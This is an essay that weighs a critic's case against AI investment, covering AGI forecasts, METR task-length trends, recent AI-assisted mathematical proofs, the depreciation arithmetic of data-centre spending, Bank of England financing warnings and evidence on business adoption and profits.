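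Storm's technical evidence came from studies of then-current models. Researchers at Apple found that a leading model could not solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, even when they gave it the method. Researchers at MIT and Harvard trained a model on the orbits of planets. It could predict where a planet would go next, but it did so using rules other than Newton's law of gravity. Storm concluded that language models, because of how they work, cannot reason or create new explanatory knowledge.

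Many AI researchers had already expressed similar doubts. The 76 percent that the AI Now Institute cited comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. The survey in AAAI (2025) asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, so it covered all current methods, not only language models. Van der Weij notes that 475 people responded, 67 percent of them from universities and 19 percent from companies. According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, said the vast investments in scaling had seemed misplaced to him.

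Optimists have predicted when AGI will arrive. Storm quotes Elon Musk, who said in 2024 that it would probably arrive by 2025, and by 2026 at the latest. Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, said in April 2025 that it would take three to five years. Four months later he co-wrote a New York Times article that called the timing uncertain.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the evaluation group METR, made a forecast that anyone could check without agreeing on what AGI means. Her middle estimate was that by the end of the year the best model would have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecasts much too conservative.

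### What the systems can do

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November, reports that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The tasks have changed since January, so the comparison is rough, but Cotra's first forecast looks better than she thought it did in March.

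The autumn's mathematical results are easier to interpret because people had tried for decades to prove them and failed, so nobody has to estimate how long a person would have taken. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures in analysis. The company described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The same month it released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the outside experts who examined the proof, accepted it but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. A start-up called Physical Superintelligence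 then used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far a quantum computer can outpace an ordinary one. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, reported in November that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

These results overturn Storm's claims that the models had peaked and could not create new knowledge. The studies he cited were about particular models in 2025, and he mistakenly treated their failures as permanent. He also mocked Dario Amodei of Anthropic for predicting in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of all code within three to six months. Storm was right that the prediction would not come true in time, and Amodei also overestimated how widely it would happen. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Storm was wrong about the direction of progress.

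It is harder to judge whether the 76 percent who thought scaling unlikely to produce AGI were right. Those who thought so because progress had stalled were mistaken, but those who thought an AGI would need a lasting memory could still be right, depending on the definition of AGI. It is also unclear what counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025, since developers have both built larger systems and changed how they train them. The survey also asked about priorities, and 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. That answer has not dated, because no theorem can show that a preference about priorities is wrong.

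### Tasks without an answer sheet

Progress has been much slower where nobody can quickly check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This requires a quick way to tell what worked. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but a new research direction may take years to produce results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to other work.

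The writer Ramez Naam thinks this makes METR's chart a bad guide to real jobs. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their models perform in the companies' own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements for models of similar ability, at a success rate of 80 percent. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's figures, roughly the difference between a full working day and a quarter of an hour, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Research tasks that nobody could have completed may explain some of the gap, an objection Naam discusses.

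METR's trend seems reliable, even if it is unclear what the trend measures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The task lengths were much less certain, and one plausible error would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 62 or 12.

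AI companies also promise that AI will speed up AI research, which would make today's spending an investment in every later model. METR investigated this at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

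Most paid work is more like designing a good test than proving a theorem, because someone has to decide what is worth doing and take responsibility for the result. AI does have the capability that critics denied, but it is concentrated in a smaller part of the economy than the boldest promises covered.

### What the investment has to earn

Storm's financial argument can hold despite his mistake about the technology. He compares the nearly $400 billion a year that the big technology companies were investing in 2025 with the $85 billion in revenue that S&P Global expected from the whole generative AI market in 2029. He also points out that the equipment wears out quickly. By his estimate, servers and networking equipment last three to five years, whereas railways last 40 to 50, so railway owners have decades to recover the cost.

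The effect of a short life is easy to calculate. Suppose companies invest $700 billion in a single year and, to keep things simple, all of it goes on AI equipment that wears out together. If they only want their money back after five years, they need $140 billion a year, after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If they also want a return of 10 percent a year, the yearly income A has to satisfy

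A × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵) = $700 billion

because a dollar that arrives in a year's time is worth only 1/1.1 of a dollar today, and later dollars are worth less still. The sum in brackets is about 3.79, so A is about $185 billion.

| Life of the equipment | Yearly income needed to recover $700 billion | Yearly income needed to earn 10 percent as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $233 billion | $281 billion |
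| 5 years | $140 billion | $185 billion |
| 45 years | $16 billion | $71 billion |

Storm's comparison with railways is right but makes the problem look worse than it is. If investors only want their money back, equipment that lasts five years has to earn nine times as much each year as a railway that lasts 45. If they want a 10 percent return, it has to earn only 2.6 times as much, because income that is decades away is worth little today. Buildings and power lines also last longer than chips, and Storm accepts that some of them would still be useful after a crash.

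The larger difficulty is that the companies spend again every year. If they invested $700 billion annually in equipment with a five-year life, they would soon need about $925 billion a year from it, more than ten times S&P Global's forecast for 2029. That gap is large, even though the forecast may well prove too low and leaves out money that companies make by using AI themselves, for example to sell more advertising.

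Storm also predicted in September 2025 that the bubble was about to burst. It had not burst by December 2026, although share prices had fallen from their peaks. A crash could still come, but Storm set no deadline, which makes the forecast as hard to check as a promise of AGI that doesn't define AGI. Investors who sold when Storm wrote would have missed a year in which spending almost doubled.

More of the money is now borrowed. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Bank's estimate that these companies have just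 over $4 trillion in debts, leases, guarantees and other commitments. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is more likely to spread. It says nobody knows how much of the investment will turn into earnings, but it does not predict that the investment will fail.

### What customers get from AI

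The money for AGI must eventually come from people and businesses that find AI useful. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Storm had cited Census Bureau figures showing that AI use was falling among companies with more than 250 employees, but use across all businesses is now rising gradually.

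Profits have not followed. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Storm had relied on a figure from a 2025 report by a group at MIT, that 95 percent of companies' generative AI trials failed to raise revenue growth. McKinsey's measure is fairer, because a trial can save money without raising revenue growth. Its result is still disappointing for an industry that needs its customers to pay much more.

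A study of programmers suggests that much of AI's benefit is lost between writing code and getting software to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described the work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to want it.

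Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, predicted roughly this. It also fits the slow progress on tasks that require judgment, since choosing what to build is one of them. Defenders of the spending can reply that the gains from electricity also came late. They may be right, but electric motors, unlike AI hardware, didn't need replacing every five years while factories reorganised around them.

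### Airlines and railways

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who helped write the ten-ability definition of AGI, thinks AI companies will struggle to make money even if customers like their products. He argues, Ma reports, that they are all "building more or less the same product", which leads to price wars while costs stay high. Airlines are in the same position, with thin margins, many competitors and high costs. They also depend on aircraft that other companies make, as AI companies depend on other companies' chips.

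There is good evidence for part of this. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in December. A company that spends billions on a better model may therefore have only a few months to charge extra for it. Ma adds that even Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer for years, has considered offering a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in one of its products because it would cost less.

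The comparison with airlines fits some companies better than others. Amazon and Microsoft are more like airports, because they rent out computers to firms that make or use models and can earn money whichever model wins. And if AI speeds up AI research as much as METR thinks, a three-month lead could grow too large for rivals to close, although the Chinese models have kept pace so far.

A more basic reply to Marcus is that airlines are not a boondoggle. Competition keeps fares low, which has often hurt shareholders but benefits passengers. If AI turns out the same way, investors will have paid for a service that everyone else gets cheaply. Optimists similarly point out that many early railway investors lost their money while the tracks stayed in use. Marcus answers that a crash in AI would leave less behind, because most chips lose their value as better ones appear. He is right about the chips,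 but the proofs, the software and the knowledge of how to train models would remain.

Marcus says that some form of AI "might well be worth the investments" if it were reliable, efficient and safe, but that it is premature to bet on the present version. He objects to the timing and the method, so someone could accept all of his criticism and still want to build AGI.

### Spending on AGI and spending on AI

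None of these figures separates what companies spend pursuing AGI from what they spend serving existing customers. The same data centre can be used for both, but either kind of spending can succeed while the other fails.

A company might borrow heavily because it expects AI to replace most office workers by 2029. If AI instead becomes an excellent assistant that most firms buy for a modest fee, the company may go bankrupt even though the technology succeeded. A company that tries and fails to build AGI could still make a good profit by renting its computers to hospitals and banks. AGI could also arrive and its builders still lose money, if five of them build it in the same year and undercut one another.

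Soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, the newsletter writer dcahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that Microsoft and Amazon seemed to be investing mainly to serve customers, while Oracle, Meta and the leading AI developers were building on a scale that only AGI could explain, with talk of data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. He thought this was odd, because progress had slowed and well-known researchers were pushing back their dates for AGI. Progress has since sped up, so that part of his argument no longer holds, but his claim that nothing short of AGI could justify the plans doesn't depend on it.

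A commenter on the post disagreed. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so ordinary AI agents that raised it by 3 percent would be worth $3.3 trillion a year, far more than the $925 billion in the earlier calculation. But the gain would go to the whole world, and the AI industry would have to collect more than a quarter of it, after running costs, to earn a 10 percent return. The price wars Marcus describes would make that difficult. The commenter also counted a fall in wages as part of the benefit, but workers would lose whatever employers saved by paying them less.

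Current demand is strong. 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) describes customers queuing for computing power in October and cloud companies' orders running into 2028. It also reports that free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid for its investments, had turned negative for the first time in years. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) likewise describes strong demand alongside "monstrous" spending. Microsoft lowered its planned investment by $5 billion that month because, according to Fitzgerald, suppliers had delivered capacity late.

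Whether full order books show that the spending is justified depends largely on who placed the orders. Storm describes chip and cloud companies that finance their own customers. Nvidia sold chips to small cloud companies and offered to buy any computing power they could not sell. He also doubted that OpenAI could pay for the $300 billion of computing it had ordered from Oracle, since it didn't have the money. An order from a bank that uses AI to catch fraud is evidence of ordinary demand, while one that an AI developer will pay for with its investors' money shows what those investors expect, which may be AGI. If the cloud companies published figures for the two kinds of order separately, anyone could see how much of the boom depends on AGI.

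Spending on AGI could also slow progress toward it. According to dcahn, the leading companies pay so much that they drain universities of doctoral students, and they concentrate on one approach because their managers plan only one to three years ahead. That approach later produced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, so it was a reasonable choice. But if good judgment or lasting memory requires a different idea, researchers who might have found it may instead be working on making language models slightly cheaper to run.

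### What else the money could do

Storm names clean energy and public health as better uses for the money, but this treats $700 billion of private investment as if a government had it to spend. If Amazon cancelled its data centres, the money would go to warehouses, shareholders or lenders, and little of it would go to public health unless a government taxed or borrowed it.

Private spending can still crowd out better projects, because they compete for the same loans, electricity and skilled workers. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be helping to push up interest rates around the world. A wind farm costs a great deal to build and very little to run, so higher interest rates hurt it more than most businesses. Borrowing to build data centres can therefore make wind farms less likely to be built, even if nobody chooses between the two.

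Electricity is the most visible resource that data centres consume. Storm cites a Department of Energy estimate that data centres of all kinds used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use as much as 12 percent by 2028, which would raise household bills. Companies can pay for the power stations and lines they need, as OpenAI has promised to do for Stargate. Water is harder to buy from elsewhere, and about two-thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in places where it is scarce.

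The question of whether the money has better uses applies most directly to tax breaks, since a state could have spent the lost revenue on schools. It also matters whether the company would have built the data centre anyway. The tax breaks for Amazon's site in Indiana, $8.2 billion over several decades, come to less than 4 percent of what Amazon planned to invest in 2026 alone. Tax breaks that small may have determined which state got the data centre, but probably not whether Amazon built one. If so, Indiana gained at another state's expense, and the two states together would have been better off if neither had offered tax breaks.

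The Bank of England says that AI investment has supported global growth, and Storm reports that in the first half of 2025 data centres added as much to American growth as the entire increase in consumer spending. These figures are weaker evidence of value than they seem. Construction adds to output while it lasts, whatever people do with the building afterwards, just as the wages of the trainees who made boondoggles in 1935 supported the economy.

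Better evidence would come from what people do with AI once it exists. The new proofs show how something can benefit the public without earning much profit. Anyone can use a theorem for free, so OpenAI will earn little directly from the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, but mathematicians will always be able to use it. A single success can also make up for a lot of waste, as some people thought the Strategic Computing Initiative's transport planner did. But few people can yet say what the proofs are worth outside mathematics, and it would be rash to compare their value with that of a specific number of hospital beds.

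The most realistic alternative to pursuing AGI may be to spend the money on using existing AI. In their New York Times article, Schmidt and Selina Xu complained that Silicon Valley was neglecting existing technology while China put it to use. Storm agrees, and adds that China has been building up solar power, batteries and electric cars at the same time. A health service could spend its share on training staff to use the models it already has. McKinsey's flat 37 percent suggests that many organisations would gain more from that than from a cleverer model. The two approaches overlap, though, because China also makes the best downloadable models, and some of the tools Schmidt and Xu wanted people to use exist because companies were trying to build AGI.

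The public could also end up paying for a failure it never chose to fund. Marcus warns that governments might feel they had to step in if AI companies collapsed and caused banks or pension funds to fail too. OpenAI once suggested a government guarantee for data centre loans, then withdrew the idea after an outcry. Airlines, which Marcus thinks AI companies will come to resemble, received federal bailouts after the attacks of September 2001 and again during the COVID-19 pandemic.
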